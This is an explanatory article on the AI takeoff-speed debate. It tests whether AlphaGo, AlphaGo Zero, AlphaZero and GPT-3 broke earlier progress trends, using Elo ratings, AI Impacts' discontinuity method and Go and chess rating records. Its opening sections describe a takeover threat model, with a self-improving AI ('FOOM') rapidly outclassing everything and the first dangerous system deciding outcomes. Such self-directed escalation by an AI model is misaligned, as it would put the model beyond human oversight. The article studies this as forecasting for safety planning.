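# Whether AlphaGo, AlphaZero and GPT-3 were discontinuous jumps in AI progress

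## The takeoff dispute and the three systems

AlphaGo, AlphaZero and GPT-3 are artificial intelligence systems that appeared between 2015 and 2020. DeepMind's AlphaGo was the first program to beat a top professional at the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi to a superhuman standard by playing only against itself. OpenAI's GPT-3 predicts text, and it turned out to handle many language tasks without special training for them.

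Writers on the long-term future of AI soon began to cite these systems in a dispute about *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, describes takeoff as AI's change from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. Some writers expect takeoff to continue earlier progress, with each system somewhat better than the last, while others expect a sudden jump. Both sides have cited the three systems' results as evidence.

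Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a long summary of the argument, explains that much practical planning depends on who is right. If AI improves gradually, people will see that something enormous is happening before the most dangerous systems exist. They can test slightly weaker systems, learn from what goes wrong and involve governments, although no single actor will steer the outcome. If AI advances in a sudden jump, the safety work has to be ready beforehand, there will be little chance for trial and error, and whoever has the first of the most dangerous systems will largely decide what happens next.

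### From 2008 to 2021

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question in a series of blog posts, later collected as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson expected a change like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people contribute many inventions over decades. Yudkowsky expected one AI to improve itself until it far outclassed everything around it, which he called "FOOM". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reproduces a statement of his view in which he said this would take weeks or hours.

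The debate was about machines that did not exist, so for some years there was little evidence to test either side's claims. Then programs began to improve very quickly at Go. Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that this confirmed his prediction, and Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Hanson granted that a small team working in secret can sometimes produce a single innovation that makes a big difference to a product, but he argued that such innovations are rare and that most of the value in a technology comes from many small ones.

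Yudkowsky pressed the point in October 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that trained without human games. Most of his 2008 argument had rested on self-improvement. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), published on the site of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works, he argued that the field had gone in two years from programs that could not challenge a professional to programs far better than every human, without any AI redesigning itself. He reasoned that if ordinary engineering could do that, fast gains did not require self-improvement.

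AlphaZero drew the same kind of reaction a few weeks later. *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, responds to readers who said AlphaZero had overturned the argument of an earlier post in the series. That post had used a graph of steady progress in chess ratings, which did not include AlphaZero, as a reason to doubt a coming intelligence explosion.

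The case for gradual progress acquired its standard text in February 2018, when Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), published an essay called "Takeoff speeds". AI Impacts had posted a review of the arguments for a jump one day earlier. That review, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), found none of them convincing but treated the question as open. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities about as broad as a human's.)

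GPT-3 gave both sides new material in 2020. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts of AI progress, commented under Yudkowsky's post on AlphaGo Zero that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. In September 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky argued for several hours on a Discord server, and this exchange is the main reason the three systems became standard examples. Yudkowsky said that people who had found Hanson persuasive in 2008 were the ones later caught unprepared by AlphaGo and GPT-3. Christiano answered that Yudkowsky was overestimating the break in the trend, and that on many tasks AI would move slowly through the human range, from beginner to best player or worker.

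| Date | Systems | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | | Hanson and Yudkowsky debate in blog posts |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo beats Fan Hui 5–0 | |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol 4–1 | |
| October 2017 | DeepMind publishes AlphaGo Zero | Yudkowsky says it supports his side |
| December 2017 | DeepMind publishes AlphaZero | |
| February 2018 | | AI Impacts reviews the arguments for a jump; Christiano publishes "Takeoff speeds" |
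| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes GPT-3 | |
| September 2021 | | Christiano and Yudkowsky argue on Discord |

### Continuous does not mean slow

To make the gradual view falsifiable, Christiano predicted that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A companion forecast is that an eight-year doubling will come before the first two-year doubling. Astral Codex Ten puts the current doubling time at about 25 years, or growth of a little under 3% a year. A four-year doubling needs growth of about 19% a year, which no country has ever sustained for long, and a one-year doubling needs 100%.

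Christiano called this "slow takeoff", a name that has confused people ever since. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, whose categories AI Impacts quotes, had used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days. A takeoff that goes from four-year doublings to one-year doublings would not be slow in Bostrom's sense or in the ordinary sense.

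Under this test, a takeoff can count as slow even if AI output triples every year. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a LessWrong post with its discussion, contains a simple model of this case. Suppose AI can do any work that humans do, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and set human output at 1. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, which raises the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81 and the total was about 1.01. The total therefore almost doubled over those four years, from 1.01 to 2, and ordinary human growth more than makes up the difference.

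If AI output instead grows tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output, since the total then goes from 1.125 to 2.25. Over the previous four years, AI added about 12% to the economy and ordinary growth added roughly as much again. That is well short of a four-year doubling, so the world fails Christiano's test. Yet the curve in this second model is smooth, though steep, which shows that the test measures steepness as a proxy for continuity.

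The word "slow" is also odd, because early output is higher in a slow takeoff, where weak AI systems already do a lot of useful work, than in a fast one, where they do almost nothing. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with a graph in which the "slow" curve lies above the "fast" one throughout. Yudkowsky disliked this framing, noting that people who expect a gradual path usually also expect the large effects to be further in the future.

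Later writers have therefore tended to drop the terms "slow" and "fast". *Continuous takeoff* is the view that each very powerful AI system will follow slightly weaker ones that had nearly as much effect. Such a takeoff may still be fast. *Discontinuous takeoff* is the view that AI will at some point jump far beyond what earlier systems and trends suggest.

A jump in level is also different from a change in rate. In a jump, the best result is far above what past progress would predict, and progress may then return to its old pace. When the rate changes, progress speeds up and stays faster, without a jump. The self-improvement that Yudkowsky described in 2008 appears to be a change in rate. AI Impacts says that in feedback loops generally, each step comes only a little faster than the one before, so the process is not strictly a discontinuity, though it could look much like one to the people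 living through it if the pace rises far enough.

### What each side claims

Christiano argues that a worse version of a thing is usually easier to build, so someone will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an extraordinarily powerful one. That slightly worse AI would still change the world nearly as much. When a great deal of money depends on a technology, many people look for improvements, so someone would soon find an easy change that multiplied its value. But he names nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to this pattern, expects jumps in fields where few people have invested, and, according to Astral Codex Ten, gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

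Yudkowsky accepts that every system has precursors, but he denies that a precursor with most of the technology must have most of the effect. A nuclear pile just short of the critical point existed perhaps an hour before the first one that passed it. When each neutron produces on average 0.999 new ones, the reaction dies out, but at 1.001 it grows without limit. Chimpanzees share most of the human brain's machinery and have built nothing comparable to what humans have built. He thinks intelligence has similar thresholds, and that one of them is an AI's ability to improve AI. He also accepts that someone can usually find, in hindsight, a quantity that rose smoothly throughout.

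Yudkowsky argues that AlphaGo broke the trend in the strength of Go programs even though it contained little new technique compared with earlier AI. That would make it a small-scale example of what he expects to see later on a large scale. Christiano replies that the break amounted to a few years of progress, in a field that had moved from lone programmers to a large corporate laboratory.

Neither man can yet cite the outcome as evidence. World output has not doubled in four years, let alone in one, and Yudkowsky thinks the economic figures may look quite ordinary until very near the end. The remaining evidence comes from smaller, well-documented cases in which a technology got much better in a short time. Go is a much better case than most because it had decades of ranked players and programs.

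### How the systems work

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player has around 250 legal moves at a typical turn, against about 35 in chess, so a program cannot look far ahead by trying every move. It is also hard to write a rule for who is winning, because Go has no simple starting point like counting the pieces in chess.

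AlphaGo handled these difficulties with two neural networks and a search. A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers in small steps until the formula gives the right outputs on many examples.

The *policy network* took a board position and gave each legal move a probability. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves that strong human players had made in about 30 million positions, then improved it by *self-play*, in which a program learns from games against itself. The *value network* took a position and estimated the chance that the player to move would win. DeepMind trained it on positions from self-play games and the results of those games.

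The third part was a *tree search*, which explored possible continuations from the current position. At each step the program chose the move with the highest sum of two terms. One was the average result of the continuations it had tried through that move. The other was a bonus that was proportional to the policy network's probability for the move and shrank as the program tried the move more often. The search therefore began with moves the policy network rated as probable and shifted towards those with better results. When it reached a new position, AlphaGo combined the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game played to the end, and used the combined figure to update the average for every move on the path that had led there. After many thousands of repetitions, it played the move it had tried most often. More computing power during a game allows more repetitions,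 so the strength of such a program depends partly on its hardware.

In October 2015 AlphaGo won all five formal games against Fan Hui, the European champion, whose professional rank was modest by East Asian standards. DeepMind announced the result the following January. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, by four games to one in Seoul. Another version, AlphaGo Master, won 60 fast online games against professionals around the start of 2017 and then beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world. "AlphaGo" therefore refers to a series of programs spanning about a year and a half, and any statement about its strength has to specify the version.

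AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017. It used no human games or hand-made descriptions of the board, and one network with two outputs replaced the earlier two networks. DeepMind also removed the quick simulated games. The program trained by playing itself, searching before every move. Because the search looks ahead, it generally picks better moves than the network would alone, so DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choices and the eventual winner. The improved network then made the next round of searches better, and the cycle repeated. According to MIRI, AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level after three days of this training. It played on a single machine with four TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks, and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

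AlphaZero, which DeepMind described in December 2017, is the same method with the remaining Go-specific parts removed. DeepMind applied it to chess, shogi and Go. The learning procedure was the same for all three games, but each had its own network, trained from scratch, so the network trained on chess could not play Go.

People who argued about takeoff in 2021 often said "AlphaZero" when they were citing results for AlphaGo Zero. When Christiano estimated how far ahead of schedule DeepMind had been, he attributed ratings to AlphaZero that come from a graph in the *Nature* paper on AlphaGo Zero. The confusion matters most for Go, where AlphaGo Zero set the famous record. Claims about chess, or about one method that works for several games, do concern AlphaZero.

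GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020, belongs to a different branch of the field. It is a single neural network with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers), over a hundred times as many as its 2019 predecessor, GPT-2. OpenAI trained it only to assign a probability to every possible next piece of a given text, where a piece is a word or a fragment of one. To write, it draws a piece according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

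People found that they could put a task into the text itself. If the text contains a few English sentences with French translations, followed by another English sentence, the most likely continuation is its translation. GPT-3 could often pick up a task from a few such examples, with no further training, and it did this far better than GPT-2. Unlike the game-playing systems, GPT-3 had no champion to defeat, so the natural measures of its progress are its average prediction error, called its *loss*, and its scores on language tests. These two measures can change in quite different ways.

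### Ratings and years of progress

For games the usual measure of strength is the Elo rating, named after Arpad Elo, the physicist who devised it for chess. Only differences between ratings mean anything. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as one point, a draw as half and a loss as zero. With no difference the formula gives 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, the figure in Princeton CITP's post. For a lead of 230 points, 10^(−230/400) is about 0.266, and 1/1.266 is about 0.79, so the stronger player should take 79% of the points. DeepMind treated 230 points as roughly one *stone*, the traditional unit of strength in Go, which originally meant one extra stone on the board for the weaker player at the start.

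At larger leads, the percentages differ little. A lead of 600 points gives 97%, 800 gives 99%, and 1,000 gives 99.7%. Once a program wins nearly every game against people, those games barely measure its strength, and its rating comes to depend on games against other programs.

A rating gain does not yet say whether progress jumped. For that one needs to know what the field was achieving before. AI Impacts defines a *discontinuity* as a rise in some measure substantially above what past progress would lead one to expect, and it expresses the size in years. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the procedure. Take the gain since the last record, divide it by the previous rate of progress per year, and subtract the years that actually passed:

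years ahead of trend = (new level − last level) / previous yearly rate − years elapsed.

Suppose the best program in some game has been gaining 50 points a year, and a new one is 600 points stronger. That is 12 years of progress at the old rate. If the last record was set a year earlier, the new program is 11 years ahead of trend, meaning the old trend would have taken another 11 years to reach its level.

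If the record had instead stood still for 12 years before the 600-point gain, the formula would give zero. AI Impacts openly accepts that a field which stagnates and then catches up all at once does not count as having had a discontinuity. The formula also helps distinguish a jump from a change of rate. If the field sped up from 50 points a year to 150 and stayed there, each yearly record would add only two years to its lead over the old trend, but after six years the lead would total 12 years. Anyone who looked only at the first and last records would see about the same lead as in the 600-point jump. AI Impacts handles this by starting a new trend once a faster pace has shown up twice in a row.

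AI Impacts counts a jump of more than ten years' progress as a discontinuity, and one of more than a hundred years' as a "large" discontinuity. It asks for at least two earlier data points to establish a trend. It separately labels a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear and the new point clearly departed from it, because when the data are scattered, a new record can land well above the best-guess trend line without being very surprising.

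### Why the measure matters

Whether a system looks like a discontinuous jump can depend heavily on which quantity is plotted and what shape the trend is assumed to have. For example, some readers of the Princeton CITP post objected that steady gains in Elo are exponential gains in quality. In reply, the post introduces a second scale, "ExpElo", which makes exactly the same predictions about who will beat whom. Raising 10 to the power of the Elo rating divided by 400 gives such a scale. A player's expected score is then his own number divided by the sum of both players' numbers. A steady gain of 50 Elo points a year, a straight line on the Elo scale, becomes exponential growth of about 33% a year on the new one.

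On the new scale, if the last record is 1, the record a year earlier was 0.75, and the new program's 600-point jump takes it to about 31.6. An exponential trend makes that jump worth 12 years of progress, as before. A straight line based on last year's gain of 0.25 makes it worth 122 years, or 121 ahead of trend, even though the programs and games are the same. AI Impacts avoids this mistake because it usually treats upward curves as exponential, but choosing a shape is not always so easy. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* reports that, with a linear or exponential trend, the largest class of British warships between 1637 and 1876 shows eleven jumps of more than ten years in one measure of size and six in another. With a hyperbolic trend, which steepens faster than any exponential, neither measure shows any.

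A rating list can also jump because of hardware, since a program plays better on a faster computer. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds one such case in 2008, when the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list rose four years ahead of trend, partly because the association had brought in new computers. Rating programs on equal hardware avoids this problem, and AI Impacts apparently had this in mind for Go. Its list of research projects, as quoted in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, gives recent Go programs as a particularly important case to check, with ratings "adjusted for hardware". But if DeepMind was willing to spend far more on computing than anyone before it, the adjustment would remove part of what happened in Go, and someone who worries about a sudden leap by a rich laboratory would want that part counted.

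Some measures are almost certain to jump. Whether a program has beaten a professional in an even game, for example, changes from no to yes on a single day, however gradual the underlying progress. AI Impacts therefore excludes first steps from zero. It also excludes measures that nobody was trying to improve, because a leap is better evidence that AI is prone to jumps if the field had been working hard on the problem. AlphaZero may have been a leap in how well one system could play several games, but AI Impacts said it was unclear whether anyone had put much effort into that before, and that it had not investigated.

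The opposite worry is that a defender of continuity can always find some smooth curve afterwards. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten complained that AlphaGo's progress looks continuous if the graph is restricted to Go, to Elo ratings, to one laboratory and to about four years of its work, but that nobody outside DeepMind could have seen that curve at the time. This seems a fair objection to any measure picked after seeing the result, but it has less force against a measure that was already in use. Katja Grace of AI Impacts had charted the progress of Go programs in players' ranks in 2013, two years before AlphaGo's first match, when she had no way of knowing which side of the dispute the graph would support.

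## Playing-strength records in Go

Before AlphaGo, Go programs improved fairly steadily, by about one stone a year for three decades according to *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013). In September 2021, Christiano, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed AI forecasts in an online chat, and Christiano used Grace's figure to estimate how far ahead of the trend DeepMind had been. During the discussion, he revised his estimate from about five years to about ten. The ratings behind the estimate are public, so anyone can recalculate it.

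### The trend before AlphaGo

Amateur Go players start at around 30 kyu and work down to 1 kyu, then become 1 dan and work up. Each rank is worth about one handicap stone, so a 3 dan who gives a 1 dan two stones should have a roughly even game. Professionals have their own scale from 1 to 9 dan, with much smaller steps.

The best evidence for the old trend comes from KGS, a server where people and programs play each other online and earn ranks from their results. Grace found that Zen19, an account running a version of Zen, one of the strongest programs of the time, had gained close to one dan a year since 2009. Sensei's Library, a wiki about Go, lists when programs reached a rank and held it for at least 20 consecutive rated games, and those dates also show a gain of about one stone a year.

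The evidence from before KGS is much weaker. Grace passes on a warning from David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, that programs then rarely entered human tournaments and so never got ratings. One useful series comes from the Ing Cup, a computer competition that ran until 2000. The winning program played strong teenagers, who gave it a large handicap. The handicap it needed fell by a little under one stone a year on average, but it dropped from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not fall at all during another three-year stretch. A four-stone gain in one year is three years ahead of a one-stone trend, so the record from before KGS also contained jumps, although the competition's results could show progress only in steps of two stones.

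By 2012 the best programs played at the level of strong amateurs. According to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*, Zen reached 6 dan on KGS at 15 seconds a move. In March of that year it beat the top professional Takemiya Masaki twice, once with five handicap stones and once with four. In June 2013 it beat another top professional with three stones in a much slower game. The association adds that nobody knows how seriously the professionals took these exhibition games.

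Christiano put the programs of 2012 at 4 to 5 dan, a little below Zen's best rank. That estimate seems about right, because programs did better in very fast games. One player in a forum thread, *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012), estimated this advantage at about one stone.

The top programs' ranks then hardly changed for about three years. When DeepMind tested the leading commercial programs for its first AlphaGo paper, the highest KGS rank that Zen or Crazy Stone had reached was still 6 dan. Progress picked up again just as AlphaGo appeared. The Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* describes a version of Zen that briefly reached the 7 dan range in January 2016, reportedly because it used neural networks. Another program, darkfmcts3, had risen two or three dan within a few months to a solid 5 dan. Other teams were therefore already getting gains from the same general technique,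 and some of AlphaGo's improvement would probably have come soon without it.

### DeepMind's ratings

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) rated the first AlphaGo in a tournament against other programs, with about five seconds per move. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., October 2017) kept the earlier ratings as fixed points and added the later versions. It named the early versions after the opponents they beat, Fan Hui (AlphaGo Fan) and Lee Sedol (AlphaGo Lee).

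| Program | Date or version | Best KGS rank | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GnuGo | 3.8 | 5 kyu | 431 |
| Pachi | 10.99 | 2 dan | 1,298 |
| Zen | 5 | 6 dan | 1,888 |
| Crazy Stone | 2015 | 6 dan | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo on a single machine | October 2015 | | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo Fan, on many machines | October 2015 | | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | | 4,858 |
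| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | | 5,185 |

The rating of 5,185 belongs to a large version of AlphaGo Zero that trained for about 40 days. The three-day version that beat AlphaGo Lee was smaller. DeepMind also rated the large version's neural network without search, playing only the move to which it assigned the highest probability. It scored 3,055, just below AlphaGo Fan running on all its machines. The blog post *truth from zero* (2017) notes that AlphaGo Zero was over 1,500 points above the best human players, which puts those players a little below 3,700.

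AlphaGo Fan's rating relative to humans is much less firm than some of the other numbers, because it depends on ten games against one man, Fan Hui, who was rated 2,908. AlphaGo won all five formal games and three of the five faster informal ones, for a score of 80%. By the Elo formula, that score implies a lead of 241 points and a rating of 3,149, almost exactly the published figure. A different result in one game would have moved the rating by roughly 90 to 140 points.

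AlphaGo's lead over other programs was hard to measure because its single-machine version won 494 of 495 games against them. DeepMind therefore also tested it with opponents given four handicap stones, which under the paper's rules amounted to three free moves. AlphaGo won 77% of those games against Crazy Stone, which corresponds to a lead of 210 Elo points. Adding 230 points for each free move gives a total lead of 900, compared with 961 in the table. The two methods agree fairly well, provided a stone is worth about 230 points.

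A different problem affects the ratings above AlphaGo Lee, which may be too high if they come mostly from games between programs of the same family. The Elo system represents strength as a single number, so if A is 300 points above B and B is 300 above C, A should be 600 above C. This can fail within a family because a new version may learn to exploit its predecessors' particular weaknesses and beat them far more often than it beats other opponents.

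In DeepMind's 2017 paper, Silver and colleagues say they included the results of the Fan Hui and Lee Sedol matches because the ratings would otherwise be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". Those matches help fix the ratings of AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee, but they provide little evidence about the 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero, which depends on games among DeepMind's own programs. Master's 60 straight wins against professionals provide little evidence either, since a perfect score sets no upper limit on its lead over them. AlphaGo Zero later beat Master by 89 games to 11 with longer time controls, which implies a lead of 363 points, close to the 327 in the table. But this match was also between two AlphaGo versions, so the implied lead could be inflated in the same way.

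### Christiano's estimate

Christiano first measured the gains in stones. He judged that AlphaGo Fan was 4 to 5 stones stronger than the programs of about four years earlier, in 2012, and that one of those stones came from using more computing power during play. On a trend of one stone a year, that is almost no lead. He then added about 8 stones for the improvement from AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero (which he called AlphaZero). That put DeepMind 7 to 10 stones ahead of trend, and he thought about 3 of those stones came from computing power. He suggested calling this a lead of six years, or perhaps five if DeepMind's way of measuring Elo had exaggerated the margin.

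About two and a half hours later he redid the sum in Elo points and found that he had been too low. He noted DeepMind's conversion of 230 points to a stone, but thought the earlier rate of progress was closer to 200 points a year. He put AlphaGo Zero about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012, and five years had passed in between:

years ahead of trend = 3,200 / 200 − 5 = 16 − 5 = 11.

He subtracted at least two years from these 11 for AlphaGo's better hardware, and some more for inflated self-play ratings, which left 7 to 9. He then said his overall best guess was probably 10, which he agreed was much bigger than 5. He also conceded that he had understated how much of the gap came from reaching Lee Sedol's level in the first place.

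His second estimate differs from his first for three small reasons. It uses a gap of about 14 stones between AlphaGo Zero and Crazy Stone, based on the published ratings, instead of 12 or 13. It also assumes a trend of 200 points a year, slightly slower than a full stone (230 points) a year, so the same gap represents more years of progress. Finally, he subtracted two years for hardware instead of three.

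Christiano was arguing for continuity, but his figure of ten years equals the threshold for a discontinuity that AI Impacts uses in its study of chess.

### How far the answer moves

Christiano's figure of 3,200 points for the gap is accurate. AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 and Crazy Stone 1,929, a difference of 3,256 points. Measuring from Zen instead would add only 41 points.

The date of the previous record is less certain. DeepMind rated the 2015 version of Crazy Stone, which came only about two years before AlphaGo Zero. Subtracting two years instead of five gives a lead of 14 years. The earlier date is still defensible, because Zen had already reached 6 dan on KGS in 2012, the same top rank that Crazy Stone had in 2015. If programs did not improve in between, the last record dates from 2012 and Christiano was right to subtract five. But if the programs of 2012 were 4 to 5 dan in slower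 games, as he said, they would have been one or two ranks weaker than Crazy Stone in 2015. The gap would then be larger than 3,200 and his method would give a lead of 12 to 14 years, so either correction makes AlphaGo Zero look more exceptional.

The yearly rate matters at least as much. DeepMind's 230 points per rank comes from the formula that KGS uses to rate people, but the ranks of the programs in the table are closer together. GnuGo at 5 kyu and Crazy Stone at 6 dan are ten ranks and 1,498 points apart, or about 150 points per rank. This figure is rough because the ranks are the highest each program ever reached and may belong to other versions. If one rank a year meant 150 points a year, the old trend was slower than Christiano thought and DeepMind was further ahead of it.

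The next table applies the same formula to different inputs, before any deductions. In every case the last record is Crazy Stone's 1,929, dated either 2012 or 2015.

| Old trend (Elo a year) | AlphaGo Fan, record from 2012 | AlphaGo Fan, record from 2015 | AlphaGo Zero, record from 2012 | AlphaGo Zero, record from 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 5.1 years ahead | 8.1 | 16.7 | 19.7 |
| 200 | 3.1 | 6.1 | 11.3 | 14.3 |
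| 230 | 2.3 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 12.2 |

Deductions can lower these figures considerably. If half of the 1,446 points between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero came from self-play inflation, removing them takes off 3.6 years at 200 points a year. Christiano's two-year deduction for hardware equals another 400 points. Grace's sources suggest a gain of about 100 points for each doubling of computing power, with smaller gains at higher levels, so 400 points would take about four doublings, or 16 times the computing power. This deduction should count only hardware beyond the usual yearly improvement, because Grace estimated that better hardware had already produced about half of the old trend. With both deductions and a trend of 200 points a year, AlphaGo Zero is roughly 6 to 9 years ahead, compared with 11 to 14 without them. Christiano's 10 is a sensible middle figure, but estimates several years higher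 or lower would also be easy to defend.

AlphaGo Fan was much less of an outlier. Measured from 2012 at 200 to 230 points a year, it was two or three years ahead of the trend, and adjusting for its 176 graphics processors would shrink that lead. It led Crazy Stone by about five stones, only a little more than the four that programs had once gained in a single year of the Ing Cup. If DeepMind had stopped after October 2015, one could reasonably argue that the result was an unusually good year in an already uneven record. The burst of progress by Zen and darkfmcts3 slightly strengthens that argument.

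It is harder to say this of AlphaGo Lee. Its rating is 1,810 points above Crazy Stone's, so if Crazy Stone's level dates from 2012, programs gained in four years what would have taken nine at the old rate. Other programs did not catch up quickly either. According to computer-go.info's list of matches, Crazy Stone lost an even game to a 3 dan professional in June 2016, three months after the match in Seoul, and Zen beat a 6 dan professional the same week with two handicap stones.

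### Stones and hindsight

Yudkowsky had argued a week earlier, in comments published with the debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), that AlphaGo contained little new technique, "yet it broke trends on Go performance". He wrote that one could list any number of earlier systems that led up to it technically, but they would not form a smooth line on a graph of Go ability.

Yudkowsky already distrusted smooth curves found in hindsight, so he was suspicious of the unit when Christiano calculated progress in handicap stones. He asked what the history of computer chess would look like if measured in pawn handicaps. Elo seemed to him the obvious measure, and he worried that somebody had tried different measures after the event until one made the result look predictable. Going from a 5 dan amateur to a 9 dan professional in four years struck him as an enormous leap. He also doubted that programs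 had been 5 dan in 2012, and wondered whether they had reached that level only under special conditions such as fast games.

His doubt about fast games was partly justified, though the effect was probably only about one stone. If the programs of 2012 were weaker than their ranks suggest, the gap between them and AlphaGo was larger, which helps his argument.

His worry about stones is better founded. In 2012 Zen beat a top professional when given a four-stone handicap. On DeepMind's scale, however, the best humans were around 1,700 points above the 6 dan programs, which is more than seven stones at 230 points per stone. The professionals may not have been trying very hard, but a likelier reason for much of the difference is that strong players make better use of a handicap, so each extra stone is worth more Elo at their level. Measured by the handicap it needed against a top professional,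 the best Go program might have gone from four stones in 2012 to none in 2016, which is one stone a year and exactly on trend, even though the same programs improved at more than twice the old rate on the Elo scale.

Christiano replied that by a stone he meant a fixed Elo difference, equal to the value of one stone between ordinary amateurs. He was using DeepMind's conversion, which he did not entirely believe either. Yudkowsky accepted this. Christiano's later calculation used Elo throughout, and using Elo, which Yudkowsky preferred, raised the estimate towards ten years.

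Christiano also denied picking the trend with hindsight, since the Go graph he had posted was from 2014. The graph actually came from Grace's report, which Yudkowsky's own institute had released a year earlier (MIRI, 2013). Grace had discussed the danger that Yudkowsky described. She advised readers to trust assessments that people had planned before they knew the results, and warned that progress that is slowing down on one measure is always speeding up on some other measure.

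This answers the objection to the trend line but does not fully answer the objection to the comparison. Although the line was drawn in 2013, someone in 2021 could still choose which version of AlphaGo to compare with it and when to start counting. Those choices can change the result from two years ahead of the trend to nearly twenty, so anyone who says that AlphaGo was on trend, or far off it, should name the version.

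### One jump or several

AI Impacts' method compares each record with the previous one, and DeepMind set four records in two years. AlphaGo Fan was about 6 years ahead of a trend of 200 points a year, if Crazy Stone's record is dated to 2015. AlphaGo Lee then gained 595 points in five months, which added 2.6 years to the lead. Master gained 1,119 points in ten months and added 4.8 years, and AlphaGo Zero gained the last 327 points and added 0.9 years. The total is the same 14 years as before, but no single step reaches ten years. The biggest step is about 8 years even on the slowest trend in the table, 150 points a year.

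On a strict reading of AI Impacts' rule, Go may have had no discontinuity, but progress sped up very sharply for about two years. DeepMind (2017) presented the results similarly, in a bar chart showing AlphaGo getting stronger from version to version. This gives Christiano's view some support, but perhaps not much. Two years is a short time for anyone outside the company to notice a new trend and respond to it, and DeepMind published the ratings of AlphaGo Lee and Master only after AlphaGo Zero had surpassed both.

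Progress inside DeepMind before October 2015 also matters. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* asks whether Go strength jumped within the company, how many designs the team tried first, and how good the second-best design was. A long series of failed designs, each better than the last, would mean that progress was gradual but outsiders did not see it.

There is no public record of those attempts, but DeepMind did test AlphaGo with parts removed. In their 2016 paper, Silver and colleagues rate a version with neither neural network at 1,457, well below Crazy Stone. A version with the policy network and quick simulated games but no value network reached 2,416, and the full single-machine program reached 2,890. The version without the value network was therefore about halfway between Crazy Stone and the full program, and each half of the gap was equal to about two and a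 half years of progress on the old trend. If different teams had published that version and the full program a couple of years apart, the graph of Go ability would have looked much smoother than Yudkowsky suggested. But nobody had released a program at that intermediate level before AlphaGo.

The 2017 paper contains a similar test that fits Yudkowsky's argument better. Silver and colleagues compared the network designs of AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero, training both on the same games. Switching to a *residual* network, a type developed for image recognition, raised the rating by over 600 points. Merging the separate policy and value networks into one added around 600 more. Each change therefore matched about three years of progress at the old rate, though these ratings come from games between nearly identical programs, where self-play could inflate ratings the most.

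## Playing-strength records in chess

Chess is a stricter test than Go of whether DeepMind broke the trend. When AlphaZero appeared in December 2017, programmers had been improving chess programs for decades, the best programs had long been stronger than any human, and the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) had yearly ratings going back to 1984.

### The Swedish list

The SSDF played programs against each other on standard computers at a slow pace. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12* (2020) lists the time limit as two hours for the first 40 moves. AI Impacts took the top program's rating at the end of each year, assumed a straight-line trend in Elo, and found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress on that trend between 1984 and 2018. Over that period the top rating rose from 1,631 to 3,502, an average of about 55 points a year.

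The one notable departure from the trend came in 2008, when the top rating rose from 2,935 to 3,238. At the earlier rate of about 57 points a year, that 303-point rise would have taken a little over five years. It took one, which makes it a jump of about four years. The SSDF introduced new computers at the same time as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, overtook Rybka 2.3.1.

In a report quoted by AI Impacts, Grace compared the Swedish list with two others that had not changed their hardware. Both also jumped when Rybka 3 appeared, though by less. The average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points at the time, which roughly accounts for the difference. Without those 120 points, the record would have been only about two years ahead of the old trend. The top rating rose by just three points in the next five years, and by 2013 it was slightly below the trend line.

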